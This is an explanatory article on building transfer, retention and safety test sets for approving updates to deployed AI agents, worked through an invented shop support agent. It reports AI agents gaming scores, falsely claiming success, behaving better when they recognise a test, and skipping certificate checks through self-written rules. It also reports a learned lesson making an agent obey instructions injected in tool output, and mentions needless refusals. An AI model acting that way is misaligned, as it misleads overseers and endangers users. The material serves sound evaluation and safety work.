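# Transfer, retention and safety evaluation sets for approving updates to deployed AI systems

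## What approving an update involves

A deployed AI system is one that people use for real work, such as a chatbot that answers a shop's customers or an assistant that writes software. Its operators keep changing it after launch by retraining it, rewording its instructions, connecting new tools or correcting the notes it keeps. Any of these changes may improve the system, do nothing, or break something that used to work, so a person or program has to decide whether the changed version goes live. The *candidate update* is the proposed change, frozen so that nobody can alter it during testing. The *incumbent* is the version now in use, which stays in use unless the candidate is approved. The *update gate* is the rule and process for choosing between them.

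For a long time, people both wrote and approved such changes. Many AI agents (programs in which a language model plans steps and calls tools to carry them out) now draft updates to themselves from their own experience. In *PACE*, which proposes a stricter acceptance test, the independent researcher ZayxShawn (2026) counts hundreds of accept-or-reject decisions in a single run of such an agent, more than most reviewers would want to read.

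### What can change

The best-known kind of update changes the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, but updates to other parts of a system can also change its behaviour while the weights stay the same. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) divides an agent into six parts: the model, the prompt (its standing instructions), persistent memory, tools, the code that coordinates the steps, and the constraints that limit what it may do. Some agents also keep skills, which are stored procedures they can reuse for similar jobs.

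*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls everything around the model's weights the harness, and gives practical reasons for changing it rather than the weights. Operators can revise a harness without paying for retraining, even when they rent the model from another company and never see its weights. They can also read the change and compare it line by line with the old version, which is hard to do with two sets of weights.

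A readable change can still be harmful. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), points out that the same content may be harmless as passing context in one conversation, unsafe as a lasting memory, and critical once it becomes a workflow rule or a skill with access to tools.

From here on, we use the invented example of an online shop that runs a customer-support agent. A customer writes that her new lamp arrived broken, and the agent tells her to post it back and wait for a refund. A staff member steps in and sends a replacement the same day. The agent then drafts a rule for its memory based on this episode: when an item arrives damaged, offer a replacement first. With the rule in place, the agent handles the lamp conversation correctly. The shop must now decide whether to keep the rule.

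### Why success on the original case proves little

The lamp conversation is weak evidence that the rule works, because the rule was written to fix that conversation and will usually do so. It may not help a customer who describes the damage in other words, or one whose parcel held four items and only one broke. The rule may also apply too broadly. If the member of staff was making an exception for a regular customer, the rule turns that favour into shop policy. Chen and colleagues describe a local success as "evidence of usefulness, not permission for broader reuse".

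*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that rewrites itself. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The part of the system that writes updates responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks on secure web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks they had never seen, even after further updates on a clean benchmark. A reviewer who looked only at the tasks that prompted the change would have had little reason to reject it.

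An update can also be approved by luck. According to ZayxShawn, the usual practice is to score each candidate on a small set of test cases and keep it if the score went up. Scores on small sets vary by chance, so an agent that tries enough changes will eventually find one that scores better without being better. Approving an update that brings no real improvement is a *false approval*; if the update makes the system worse, it is also a *harmful approval*. In ZayxShawn's test on two small models, with one real improvement hidden among noisy proposals, between 30% and 42% of the changes that this rule accepted failed to raise accuracy on fresh problems. The test covers only prompt edits and simple school mathematics, and each figure averages five runs, so the exact rates will not carry over to a shop's chatbot, but false approvals should arise there in the same way.

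Approval also depends on the *grader*, the program, model or person that scores an answer. A candidate can get a higher score without getting better at the job. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the score used for acceptance rose while correctness by an outside measure fell.

### Three questions and three test sets

These failures differ enough that the shop cannot detect them all with one test score. It needs separate sets of cases to test whether the rule helps with damaged-goods complaints that were not used to write it, whether the agent still handles everything else it used to handle, and whether it still stays within its limits.

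The *transfer set* holds tasks that the update should help with but that nobody used to build it. For the shop, these are complaints about other products, with different wording and complications. The *retention set* holds tasks that the system could already do and that users expect it to keep doing, such as tracking a parcel, correcting an invoice or cancelling an order. The *safety set* tests behaviour that must stay within stated limits even if the update improves other results. Its cases might include a stranger trying to get a customer's address, or a customer pressing for a larger refund than the agent may grant on its own.

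*When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a gate for memory updates that measures a candidate's gain on related target tasks, how often the candidate fails falsification tests, and how much it damages earlier abilities. The gate rejected 101 candidates that a gain threshold alone would have approved. On average, they failed 22.82% of the falsification tests and damaged 4.85% of earlier behaviour. The paper describes some of the high-gain candidates as unsafe shortcuts. It also reports the opposite type, local fixes that did no harm but hardly transferred.

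*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) similarly treats generalization, retention and safety as separate goals, along with learning speed and efficiency. The survey rates retention as the most neglected of the five. It is neglected because most benchmarks reset the agent between tasks, so the agent has no chance to forget anything.

All three sets lose their value if the update was in effect written to pass them. The *modification path* is everything that can shape or carry out an update, including the system itself, its optimiser, its training data, its developers' tuning and the feedback these receive. The modification path may use a *development set* freely while candidates are being developed. The final decision needs an *audit set*, which stays hidden from the modification path and is used only to judge a frozen candidate. Lonkar adds that if developers use an audit result to repair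 a candidate, the repaired version needs new audit cases, because the old ones have now influenced it. Wei and colleagues similarly let a candidate revise its own internal checks but not the final assessment.

### The basic measures

Gain is the simplest. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same transfer tasks and subtract:

*G* = (share of transfer tasks the candidate solves) − (share the incumbent solves)

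Testing both versions of the system on the same tasks is called a *paired comparison*. It ensures that neither version scores higher merely because it was given easier tasks. The difference between their scores depends only on the tasks that one version solves and the other fails.

The measure for old tasks comes from continual learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems which learn one task after another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, trained a model on *T* tasks in sequence and, after each one, tested it on all of them. Write *R*(*i*, *j*) for its accuracy on task *j* just after it has learned task *i*. Backward transfer is then the later score minus the earlier score, averaged over all tasks but the last:

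BWT = [ (*R*(*T*, 1) − *R*(1, 1)) + … + (*R*(*T*, *T*−1) − *R*(*T*−1, *T*−1)) ] / (*T* − 1)

Positive backward transfer means that later learning helped with old tasks. Large negative backward transfer is known as catastrophic forgetting. In one experiment, an ordinary network learned to recognise handwritten digits at twenty different rotations, one rotation at a time. With a single pass through the data for each rotation, backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes it was −0.40, meaning that accuracy on the earlier rotations had dropped by an average of forty percentage points since the network learned them. More training on each new task made the forgetting much worse, which is a good reason to distrust an approval process that tests only the new task.

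An update gate faces one change at a time, so the formula shrinks to a single subtraction. *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks* (2020) defines this one-step version as performance on old tasks after one more round of learning, compared with performance before it (the paper counts errors instead of successes, so there a positive number is the bad one). For the gate:

*B* = (share of retention tasks the candidate solves) − (share the earlier version solves)

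Whether an update appears to cause a loss depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Suppose an agent solved 70% of invoice questions when it first learned to handle them, later reached 90%, and now solves 80%. Backward transfer in the original sense, which compares the current score with the first, is +10 points. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* also gives a forgetting measure that starts from the best score ever reached, and by that measure the agent has lost 10 points. Both figures are correct. A gate therefore has to specify its *reference version*, a fixed earlier version against which it counts losses, whatever updates have gone live since.

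The basic safety measure is the violation rate *V*, the number of safety cases in which the system breaks a rule divided by the number of safety cases run. The survey lists a similar measure, the Risk Ratio, which gives the frequency of violations for each kind of rule. This breakdown is useful because a leaked address and an unauthorised refund need different fixes. A low *V* can be misleading on its own, because an agent that refuses every request never breaks a rule. The retention set is needed to show that such an agent has become useless.

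### The simplest gate

Put together, the measures give a short rule. Approve the candidate only if

- *G* ≥ *δ*, where *δ* is the smallest gain worth having;
- *B* ≥ −*ε*, where *ε* is the *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss that an approved update may cause;
- every safety condition holds.

If the update fails any condition, the current system stays deployed. Whoever runs the approval process must set *δ*, *ε* and the safety conditions before seeing any results, or they will be strongly tempted to adjust them.

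Lonkar states nearly this rule for agents with several goals and several abilities to protect. He requires enough gain on at least one main goal and no excessive loss on any protected ability. He measures gains against the incumbent, because the candidate would replace it, and losses against the fixed reference. If losses were measured against each update's immediate predecessor, ten updates that each lost four points could lose forty points in total, even though each loss seemed acceptable at approval.

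Lonkar requires an update to meet every condition separately. If a shop instead used a single score, such as gain minus a penalty for each violation, a large enough gain could offset any number of leaked addresses. Lonkar also suggests that checks on requirements of this kind should be mechanical where possible, such as a fixed list of permitted tools, a spending ceiling or a required human approval. The gate in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) also checks each condition separately. It sets a tolerance for losses on every earlier family of tasks, so a large improvement elsewhere cannot make up for a loss beyond that tolerance.

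Averages can hide losses within the retention set too. A 5% margin over 300 old tasks allows 15 failures. If all 15 were among 30 invoice questions, the agent would fail half of those questions and still pass. *ESCROW* (2026), a method for maintaining agents in companies with strict policies, sets a minimum score for each task category, equal to (1 − *ε*) times the category's score under a fixed baseline. If no candidate meets every minimum, the baseline stays in use.

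A hard safety condition can block a very useful update because of one odd case or a grading mistake, and a small *ε* will reject some good candidates. These are good reasons to check the odd case by hand and choose the margins carefully, but weak reasons to let gains offset safety violations, because a customer whose address leaks does not benefit when someone else gets a replacement lamp sooner.

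Many working gates do less than this. *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026) describes a gate that checks whether an update has the right format, applies to the right family of tasks, rests on evidence, respects fixed policies and fits with existing entries. These checks on the update itself are sensible, but the paper acknowledges that they do not amount to full regression testing, and an update could pass them all and still break old tasks.

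### Where the rule comes from

The retention set applies regression testing, the oldest precedent for this kind of approval, to AI systems. Programmers keep a collection of tests that their software has passed and rerun them after every change. If a test that used to pass now fails, that suggests the change broke something, and they usually hold the change back until someone has fixed the problem.

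Continual learning research applied the idea as a constraint on training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed a method that stores some examples from each old task, then searches for the change that most reduces error on the new task without raising the error on any stored set. Performance on old tasks can still improve. This constraint has the same form as the gate above with *ε* set to zero.

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a framework for a program that becomes a more general problem solver by inventing its own problems and working through them. At each step, the program searches for a new task and a modification of its solver. It accepts each pair only after showing that the old solver cannot do the new task and that the modified solver can do both the new task and every task learned before. Schmidhuber expected retesting the earlier tasks to take much of the effort, because the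 list keeps growing. He therefore proposed recording which parts of the solver each task depends on, so that only the tasks affected by a modification need another test.

He also described softer versions of PowerPlay. One accepts a change if the probability of forgetting any earlier solution stays below a set threshold. Another lets the solver lose some old abilities if the total cost across all tasks goes down, a trade that is not allowed under a modern gate where safety is concerned. Unlike that gate, PowerPlay has no safety set, counts one newly solved task as sufficient progress, and lets the system write its own tests. A gate for deployed systems keeps the requirement that old tasks still work, and adds unseen tasks and hard limits set from outside the system.

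PowerPlay's strict rule suits programs that give the same answer every time, which language-model agents often don't. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports rerunning an agent with a byte-identical package. Only the randomness in the model's output differed, but the rerun produced failures on 25.9% of the tasks that the agent had previously solved at every attempt. A gate that tolerated no failures would therefore have rejected an unchanged agent.

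### The shop's decision

To avoid that kind of noise, this example assumes that the shop's agent is deterministic, so it always gives the same reply to the same message with the same memory. One run per case is enough, and any difference between the two versions comes from the new rule. No earlier update has gone live, so the incumbent is also the reference version. The shop will approve the update if it shows any gain on the transfer set, a loss of at most 5% on the retention set, and no violations on the safety set.

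The transfer set has 200 complaints about damaged goods. The candidate alone solves 24 of them, and the incumbent alone solves 12. The two versions either both solve or both fail each of the other 164. The gain is (24 − 12) / 200, or 6 percentage points.

The retention set has 300 tasks, all of which the incumbent solved. The candidate fails 9 of them. These are *negative flips*, cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Backward transfer is 291/300 − 1, or −3%, which is inside the margin. The incumbent had a perfect score, so the candidate could at best have matched it. The candidate breaks no rule on 1,000 safety cases.

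| Set | Cases | Result | Requirement | Raw verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 200 | +6 points | above 0 | pass |
| Retention | 300 | −3% | no worse than −5% | pass |
| Safety | 1,000 | 0 violations | 0 violations | pass |

A gate that checks only these raw scores approves the rule, and the shop might then try it on a small share of real conversations, a *canary release*, before giving it to everyone. But the 1,500 test cases are only a sample of what customers might ask next month. A different 200 complaints could have split 19 to 17. A different 300 old tasks could have turned up 16 failures, one more than the margin allows. A fault that shows up in one safety case out of 2,000 would be missing from a set of 1,000 about six times in ten. The shop needs confidence bounds as well as raw scores to judge whether it has enough evidence to approve the rule.

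## How transfer, retention and safety sets are built

A confidence bound applies only to the kinds of cases in the test set. If all 200 of the shop's damage complaints concern lamps, a tight bound on the gain is good evidence about lamps but poor evidence about sofas. The shop therefore has to choose suitable cases before statistics can help, and it has to choose them differently for each of the three sets.

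### Transfer: from the claim to the cases

The first step is to write down what the update claims to teach. A shop's rule such as "When an item arrives damaged, offer a replacement first" leaves unclear, for example, whether a dented box counts as damage. *When Should Agents Remember?* requires four fields for every proposed lesson. The precondition states when the lesson applies, and the behaviour field states what the agent should then do differently. The expected effect is a result that a program can check for afterwards, and the verifier is the program that scores the task. For the shop's rule, the precondition might be that the customer reports an item broken on arrival, and the expected effect might be a replacement offer on record before any refund. With these fields filled in, anyone writing test cases knows which conversations the rule should change and how.

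The next step is to collect cases that differ increasingly from the original episode. The nearest cases repeat the pattern with different particulars, such as a broken mug instead of a broken lamp. Slightly farther cases also change the presentation, so the customer writes in Spanish or mentions the damage in the last line of a complaint about late delivery. The farthest cases change the conditions. For example, only one of four items broke, or the product has sold out and the agent can't offer a replacement. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) build held-out cases for their trading agents in a similar way. Their near cases use new market data, and their far cases change the presentation or the opponents.

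It's worth scoring each distance separately. The shop's 6-point gain on its 200 complaints could break down like this:

| Distance from the lamp episode | Cases | Candidate alone solves | Incumbent alone solves | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pattern | 80 | 16 | 2 | +17.5 points |
| Changed surface | 70 | 6 | 3 | +4.3 points |
| Changed conditions | 50 | 2 | 7 | −10 points |

With these numbers, the rule helps with simple breakages and does harm in complicated ones. The overall gain therefore depends heavily on how many cases of each kind the shop included. A set of only close cases would have shown a gain of 17.5 points. The shop should choose the mix in advance, preferably to match the complaints it receives.

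The test set should also include cases where the agent might wrongly apply the rule, such as when a customer dislikes the colour of her lamp or dropped it herself. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, recommends testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it shouldn't, because a one-sided test set biases the system towards that side. A preliminary study in *When Should Agents Remember?* supports this advice. Agents wrote free-form lessons after finishing tasks, and the researchers tried each lesson on related tasks and on similar-looking tasks where it didn't apply. Many lessons helped on the related tasks but did damage on the lookalikes, and broad lessons did more damage than those with explicit conditions.

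Every case needs a correct outcome that people can agree on. Anthropic's guide suggests that two experts should independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict, and that each task should come with a worked solution that passes all its graders. Its example of a flawed task tells an agent to write a script without saying where to save it, though the hidden test checks only one folder. When a capable model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is more often a broken task than a lack of ability.

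Finally, the shop has to divide its material between development and testing without putting near-copies in both sets. Suppose the customer with the broken lamp wrote three times. If the shop assigns messages at random, it may write the rule from her first message and test it on her second. Assigning all of a customer's messages to the same set prevents this. Fifty rewordings of the lamp conversation by a language model should also stay together, because they come from one source. Lonkar adds that cases from one user session are not independent, so counting them as if they were makes the result look more certain than it is.

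Splitting by date adds a different protection, because a complaint that arrives after the shop has frozen the candidate can't have influenced it. Later complaints may also reflect a new courier or product range, but the shop has to wait for them to come in. Regular customers will still appear both before and after the date, so a careful shop also splits by customer.

### Retention: what to take from the archive

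Every task that the agent solves is a candidate for the retention set. In Anthropic's guide, tasks "graduate" into a regression suite. A team starts with tasks that the agent mostly fails, improves the agent until it mostly passes them, and then moves them into the suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100%. Anthropic also recommends turning failures that users report into test cases, starting with those that affect users most. It considers 20 to 50 tasks enough for a young agent, because early changes tend to have large effects. A mature agent needs more tasks because the losses worth catching are smaller.

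A recorded pass can be unreliable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 84 passes that five agent configurations had earned on long professional tasks. It checked whether the benchmark's grader gave the same verdict when rerun on the saved output, whether the answer came from traceable work, whether the agent had told the truth about finishing, and whether the result held over five runs. Only 19 of the 84 met all four conditions. Some runs had produced correct-looking values without computing them. A retention set built from such passes would reward later versions for making up answers.

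The archive also mirrors what customers ask most, and frequency is a poor guide to importance. A simple correction is to give each task *i* a weight:

*w*(*i*) = (how often the task comes up) × (cost of one failure)

The weighted loss is then the sum of *w*(*i*) times the loss on task *i*, divided by the sum of the weights. Suppose customers ask the shop to track a parcel 6,000 times a month, and each failure costs about $1 in staff time. They ask for an invoice correction 300 times a month, and each failure costs $20. Both kinds of task get a weight of 6,000, although parcel tracking is twenty times as common.

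Weighting can't make up for a skill that is missing from the set. Suppose two customers in 10,000 report that a charger is overheating, and the agent must tell them to unplug it and must alert a person. A random sample of 300 conversations will probably contain no such report. The shop has to add perhaps twenty of these cases and set a separate minimum score for them, as *ESCROW* does for each task category. They need a separate minimum because any estimate of the cost of a house fire is too uncertain to weigh against faster parcel tracking. The shop can scale the cases down to their true share when it calculates the overall average.

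### Why an unchanged agent fails its own archive

The shop's agent is assumed to be deterministic. Most other agents vary randomly between runs, so a retention set built from past successes can include tasks the agent passed by chance. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the problem to flaky tests in software, which pass on one run and fail on the next even though the code hasn't changed.

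If an agent solves each of 300 tasks 90% of the time, and all 300 were archived because it solved them once, it will fail about 30 of them on a rerun with nothing changed. That is a 10% loss compared with the archive's perfect record, so a gate with a 5% margin would reject an identical copy of the agent.

Tasks usually differ in difficulty, which makes the size of the effect less obvious. If the agent solves a task with probability *p*, that task enters the archive with probability *p* and then passes the rerun with probability *p* again. The expected pass rate of the archive is therefore

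(average of *p*²) / (average of *p*)

This equals 100% only if the agent always solves every task that it can solve at all.

The effect can be estimated for a real benchmark from published figures. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) ran an agent without memory three times on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of jobs on websites. The agent passed 54.8% of tasks on average, 65.4% at least once and 43.3% all three times. These figures imply that it passed about 12.4% of tasks exactly twice and 9.7% exactly once. For two runs picked at random, the chance that a task passes both is 43.3% plus a third of 12.4%, or about 47.4%. Dividing this by 54.8% gives the chance that a task passed in one run is also passed in another, which is about 87%. If an archive held every task this agent passed in one run, the agent would therefore fail about 13% of them on the next run, even without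 an update.

By the same arithmetic, the unchanged agent would pass on a second run about 16% of the tasks it failed the first time. A team that fills its transfer set with past failures and tests only the candidate on them will therefore see a gain from almost any update, even one that changes nothing.

Rerunning the old version alongside the candidate removes both errors from the comparison. If the old version now fails 30 of the 300 archived tasks and the candidate fails 39, the estimated loss is 3 points. Comparing the candidate with the archived results would have shown a loss of 13 points. The old version is the reference version when measuring losses and the incumbent when measuring gains. The evaluator should run both versions the same number of times and under the same conditions, because a website that is slow only during the candidate's runs can otherwise look like a regression.

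Running each version once may not be enough to detect a small drop in performance. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) compared an agent's original skill with the version produced by thirty rounds of rewriting, running every task at least sixteen times with one model. The rewritten skill scored lower in all sixteen full evaluations, averaging 26.7% against the original's 39.9%. Each version's scores had a standard deviation of about 4 points across evaluations. A 13-point drop is clear despite that variation, but a 3-point drop could easily disappear or look like a gain in a single pair of runs.

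Scores often vary this much between repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared many agent configurations on four tasks and found that differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for about 54% of the variance in scores.

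It is better to keep tasks that the agent solves only some of the time, and run them more often, than to drop them from the retention set. Dropping them reduces the noise, but a few successful attempts can't establish that the agent solves the remaining tasks reliably. In the byte-identical rerun, the failure rate on tasks that had been solved at every attempt was 25.9%. Dropping the inconsistent tasks also removes the abilities that are most likely to slip. An agent that handles difficult invoice disputes correctly 70% of the time is still useful, and a retention set without those disputes would miss an update that lowered the rate to 40%.

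### Safety: cases built from limits

For a safety set, the shop starts from its limits rather than from anything the agent has done well. For each limit, someone writes cases in which the agent has an opportunity or a reason to cross it. A reasonable first version covers at least these areas:

| Area | Example | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | A customer wants help altering a receipt | No usable help in the reply |
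| Unauthorised actions | A replacement would cost more than the agent may approve | No order above the limit in the database |
| Data handling | A stranger asks where another customer lives | The address in no reply and no outgoing message |
| Pressure | A customer threatens a bad review ten messages in a row | The refund limit still holding at the end |
| Needless refusal | A customer asks which address is on her own order | A correct answer after an identity check |

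The last row tests whether the agent now refuses legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones, a likely side effect of an update that tightens privacy rules. The retention set only partly covers this defect, since ordinary tasks such as tracking a parcel just show whether the agent has become useless in general.

Graders should check the result of the agent's actions, since its closing message may be wrong, and also the steps it took. Anthropic sketches a refund test that checks whether the payment system recorded the refund, whether the agent verified the customer's identity, and whether the amount was at most $100. With the first check alone, an agent could skip the identity check and still pass. Sediqin and colleagues cite a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which 27% to 78% of agents' reported successes involved a breach of the required procedure.

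The shop should score pass-or-fail requirements separately from those that are a matter of degree. Leaking an address is a failure, however polite the message. How kindly the agent explained a refusal should get a graded score with a threshold. Lonkar recommends giving every mandatory check a fixed version, an owner and a defined consequence when it fails. He would let a trained classifier help sort cases, but not act as the only barrier against something unacceptable. Needless refusals fit best among the graded requirements, with a limit on how far their rate may rise, because a single over-cautious reply is only an annoyance and rejecting updates over one would soon mean rejecting every update.

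Tests for past incidents belong in the set permanently. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* calls for the team responsible for each production incident to write a test for it. The whole suite reruns whenever somebody changes the agent's instructions or skills, and a person reviews any skill change that lowers the pass rate before it goes live.

Incidents with agents are hard to reproduce because the model may not make the same mistake twice. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records everything unpredictable in a run, such as the model's replies and the results of tool calls. A later test plays back some of these recordings and runs the rest of the system live with its new code. In a small trial on six recorded failures with simulated model replies, the tests failed on faulty code and passed on both repaired code and harmless changes. Chawla and Koul then altered the repaired tools in various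 ways, and the tests caught every alteration that let the original unsafe action through. A simpler method that played back everything caught none of them, because the new code never ran. The partial playback method can test a new refund tool against a recorded reply, but the shop's replacement rule changes the reply itself, so the model has to run live and its replies can vary again.

General safety cases may include few or none on the subject of a particular update. Of the shop's 1,000 cases, perhaps five involve damaged goods, and the new rule is most likely to affect those. The shop should add cases based on the rule: a customer who reports the same lamp broken three times, one who wants the replacement sent to a different address, and one whose broken item costs far more than the agent may give away.

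Public test suites can supply the more general part. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. *When Should Agents Remember?* uses it to measure how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, how often it withstands attacks, and how often it does both. The combined score is needed because an agent that ignored everything it read would withstand every attack. An update that makes the agent more helpful can do badly on this test, because an agent that follows instructions more readily may also follow the attacker's.

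The checks by Sediqin and colleagues test honesty, which many task suites leave out, and can be added to an existing benchmark. To find false claims of success, their program reruns the grader on the agent's saved output and compares the verdict with the agent's final message. Every model they tested made some claims of success that the rerun disproved. They don't ask another model to spot such claims directly. In earlier work they cite, confident wording skewed the verdicts of model judges, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither suite contains the shop's refund limit or its rules on addresses, so the shop still has to write those cases itself.

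### A worked case: Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution

Falsification-Gated Self-Evolution, the method in *When Should Agents Remember?*, builds new tests for each proposed memory. The agent first drafts a lesson with the four fields described above. The system then applies the lesson temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on three test sets, which by default hold 8, 16 and 16 cases.

The target set contains cases that meet the lesson's precondition but differ from the original episode in wording, details or the sequence of tool calls. The regression set contains archived tasks that the current agent already solves. The falsification set is the unusual one, because it looks for the places where the lesson is most likely to go wrong. It combines four kinds of case:

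- boundary cases, where it is nearly a toss-up whether the precondition holds;
- cases close to the lesson's subject that violate its precondition;
- tasks that the agent already solves and that resemble the original episode;
- decoys, which look like target cases but call for different behaviour.

For each kind of case, the system ranks the available cases by a risk score and selects those with the highest scores. A boundary case, for example, scores lower the further it is from the threshold at which the lesson begins to apply.

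Write *s*(new) for the agent's score on a case with the lesson and *s*(old) for its score without. The gate calculates three statistics:

- *G* = the average of *s*(new) − *s*(old) over the target set;
- *P* = the share of falsification cases where the score drops or the expected effect fails to appear;
- *D* = the average drop over the regression set, counting any improvement as zero.

It commits the lesson to memory if *G* ≥ 3%, *P* ≤ 5% and *D* ≤ 1%. With 16 falsification cases, one failure is already 6.25%, so in practice a lesson that fails a single case outright is out. (The check for the expected effect has to count as satisfied wherever the lesson should stay inactive, or every decoy would be a failure.)

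Three cases in the paper show the possible outcomes. An airline agent learned to select round-trip mode and fill in both dates when a customer gives both. The lesson passed all 16 of its falsification cases, and the gate committed it. A calendar agent learned to edit the existing event whenever a request mentions rescheduling. This lesson brought a gain of 10.4%, but it failed 3 of 16 cases because it also applied when the user wanted a second event or only a changed reminder. The system allows one attempt to narrow a precondition if that could separate the good uses from the bad. The narrower lesson applied only when exactly one event matched and the user asked to change its time. It kept a gain of 7.6% and failed no cases, so the gate accepted it. In AgentDojo, an agent learned to act on urgent instructions in tool output without checking them against the user's request. This helped on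 several target cases but failed 5 of 16 falsification cases, many of which were effectively attacks, even if not labelled as such. No simple precondition could have fixed the lesson, and the gate rejected it.

To find out what each part contributes, the researchers removed one at a time:

| Version of the gate | Target gain | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
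| Complete | 12.9% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| No target cases | 9.8% | 11.9% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| No falsification cases | 11.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
| No regression archive | 12.2% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |
| Language model as judge | 10.1% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 9.4% |

Removing the falsification cases nearly tripled the share of committed updates that did harm, and removing the archive quadrupled regression damage. Yet success on WebArena fell only from 39.8% to 37.4% in the first case and to 38.2% in the second. A team watching only the overall success rate would have had little reason to think its gate had become so much worse. As the last row shows, replacing the programs that check results with a language model's judgment reduced safety almost as much as dropping the falsification cases.

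These figures support having all three sets, but they don't isolate the value of each. The falsification set contains some solved tasks, so it overlaps with the regression archive. The paper's appendix describes a "no falsification" variant that commits anything that improves the original episode. If the table's 10.6% comes from that variant, it reflects the loss of more than one check.

Because the damage statistic *D* counts drops and ignores improvements, random variation between runs can only push it up. Suppose an agent solves each archived task 90% of the time and a new lesson changes nothing. If each version runs once, the old one passes and the new one fails on 9% of tasks on average, far above the 1% limit. With 16 tasks, this harmless lesson would pass the gate only about one time in five. The method repeats runs and matches random seeds where it can, which reduces the problem but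 does not remove it. Lin and colleagues also count only drops, but they subtract the drop that an agent without any updates shows over the same period. A gate could do the same by running the old version twice.

### Who should write the tests

In this method, the proposer has considerable influence over how its own proposal is tested. Its precondition determines which cases count as targets, and its description guides the search for counterexamples. The proposer also names the verifier, although in the experiments this was a checker that the benchmark provided.

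It makes sense to use the update's description when choosing test cases, because harmful updates tend to fail near the edge of their stated scope, where random cases rarely fall. In a comparison of selection methods, a targeted mixture of about eight cases exposed roughly twice as many bad updates as eight random ones. Using only boundary cases or only archived tasks also exposed more bad updates than random choice, but fewer than the mixture.

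A misleading description of an update can lead to misleading tests. If the stated precondition is very narrow, the target cases will cover only situations where the update works. That does little harm if the system switches the lesson off everywhere else, as this one does. But the shop's agent stores its rule as a sentence in memory, and the model may apply it to a late parcel or a wrong colour whatever the stated precondition. Similarly, if the agent that learned to skip certificate checks on secure connections had described its change as a fix for failed downloads, tests written from that description might never have covered security.

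If the same language model writes both the update and the test cases, it may overlook the same situation in both. *When Should Agents Remember?* keeps only generated cases that a program can score reliably. This removes ambiguous cases but also excludes tests for any harm that a program can't detect, such as a curt tone towards grieving customers.

A sensible compromise is to use the description to add tests but never to remove any. At the shop, a support supervisor could read the replacement rule and write fifty cases intended to break it. A colleague who hasn't seen the rule would draw the retention tasks from last month's conversations, and the shop would run all the standing safety cases, however the agent describes its update.

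## Keeping the test sets out of the system's reach

The supervisor's fifty cases stay useful only while nothing that helps write updates has learned from them. Suppose the shop saves them in the archive where its agent looks up old conversations. Even if nobody intends to cheat, the agent may retrieve several of them when it next drafts a rule about damaged goods. The rule will then fit those cases because it was drafted from them, just as the first rule fitted the lamp conversation.

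Even if the cases are in a locked folder, information about a test can reach the modification path in other ways. Training data may contain the cases. The agent, or the people who tune it, may learn from the scores. A system that can run code may find the test files or the grader, or change the logs that the grader reads. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would with customers.

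### Test cases in the training data

Public test suites are the most exposed, because developers train models on huge amounts of web text and anyone can post a benchmark and its solutions online. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used SWE-bench, a popular set of real software bugs, and thought their models had probably seen it in training. They also used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, which they considered less exposed because fewer people use it.

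A leak does less damage when the candidate and the incumbent run on the same model, because both get the same help and much of it cancels out in a paired comparison. The danger is greater when the update switches to a newer model, since perhaps only that model has seen the cases. Suppose 20 of the shop's 200 damage complaints have leaked, and the new model solves all 20 but would have solved only 12 without the leak. The leak adds 4 points to its gain, two-thirds of the 6 points that got the replacement rule past the simple gate.

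Private cases can leak too. If the shop tests its agent through the same software that serves customers, that software may store the test conversations with the real ones, and next month's retraining will include them. The shop can prevent this by labeling test traffic and keeping it out of the archive. If it rents its model, it also needs the provider to promise not to train on its messages, though it can't easily check that the provider keeps that promise.

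Test owners can detect some leaks by putting a marker string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, in every test file. Model developers can then filter any document containing the string out of their training data. If a trained model can complete the string from its first half, its training data almost certainly included a test file. If it can't, the test may still have leaked, because somebody may have translated the questions or copied them without the marker. Cases that customers sent in after the model's training cutoff give better protection.

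### Why a secret set still leaks

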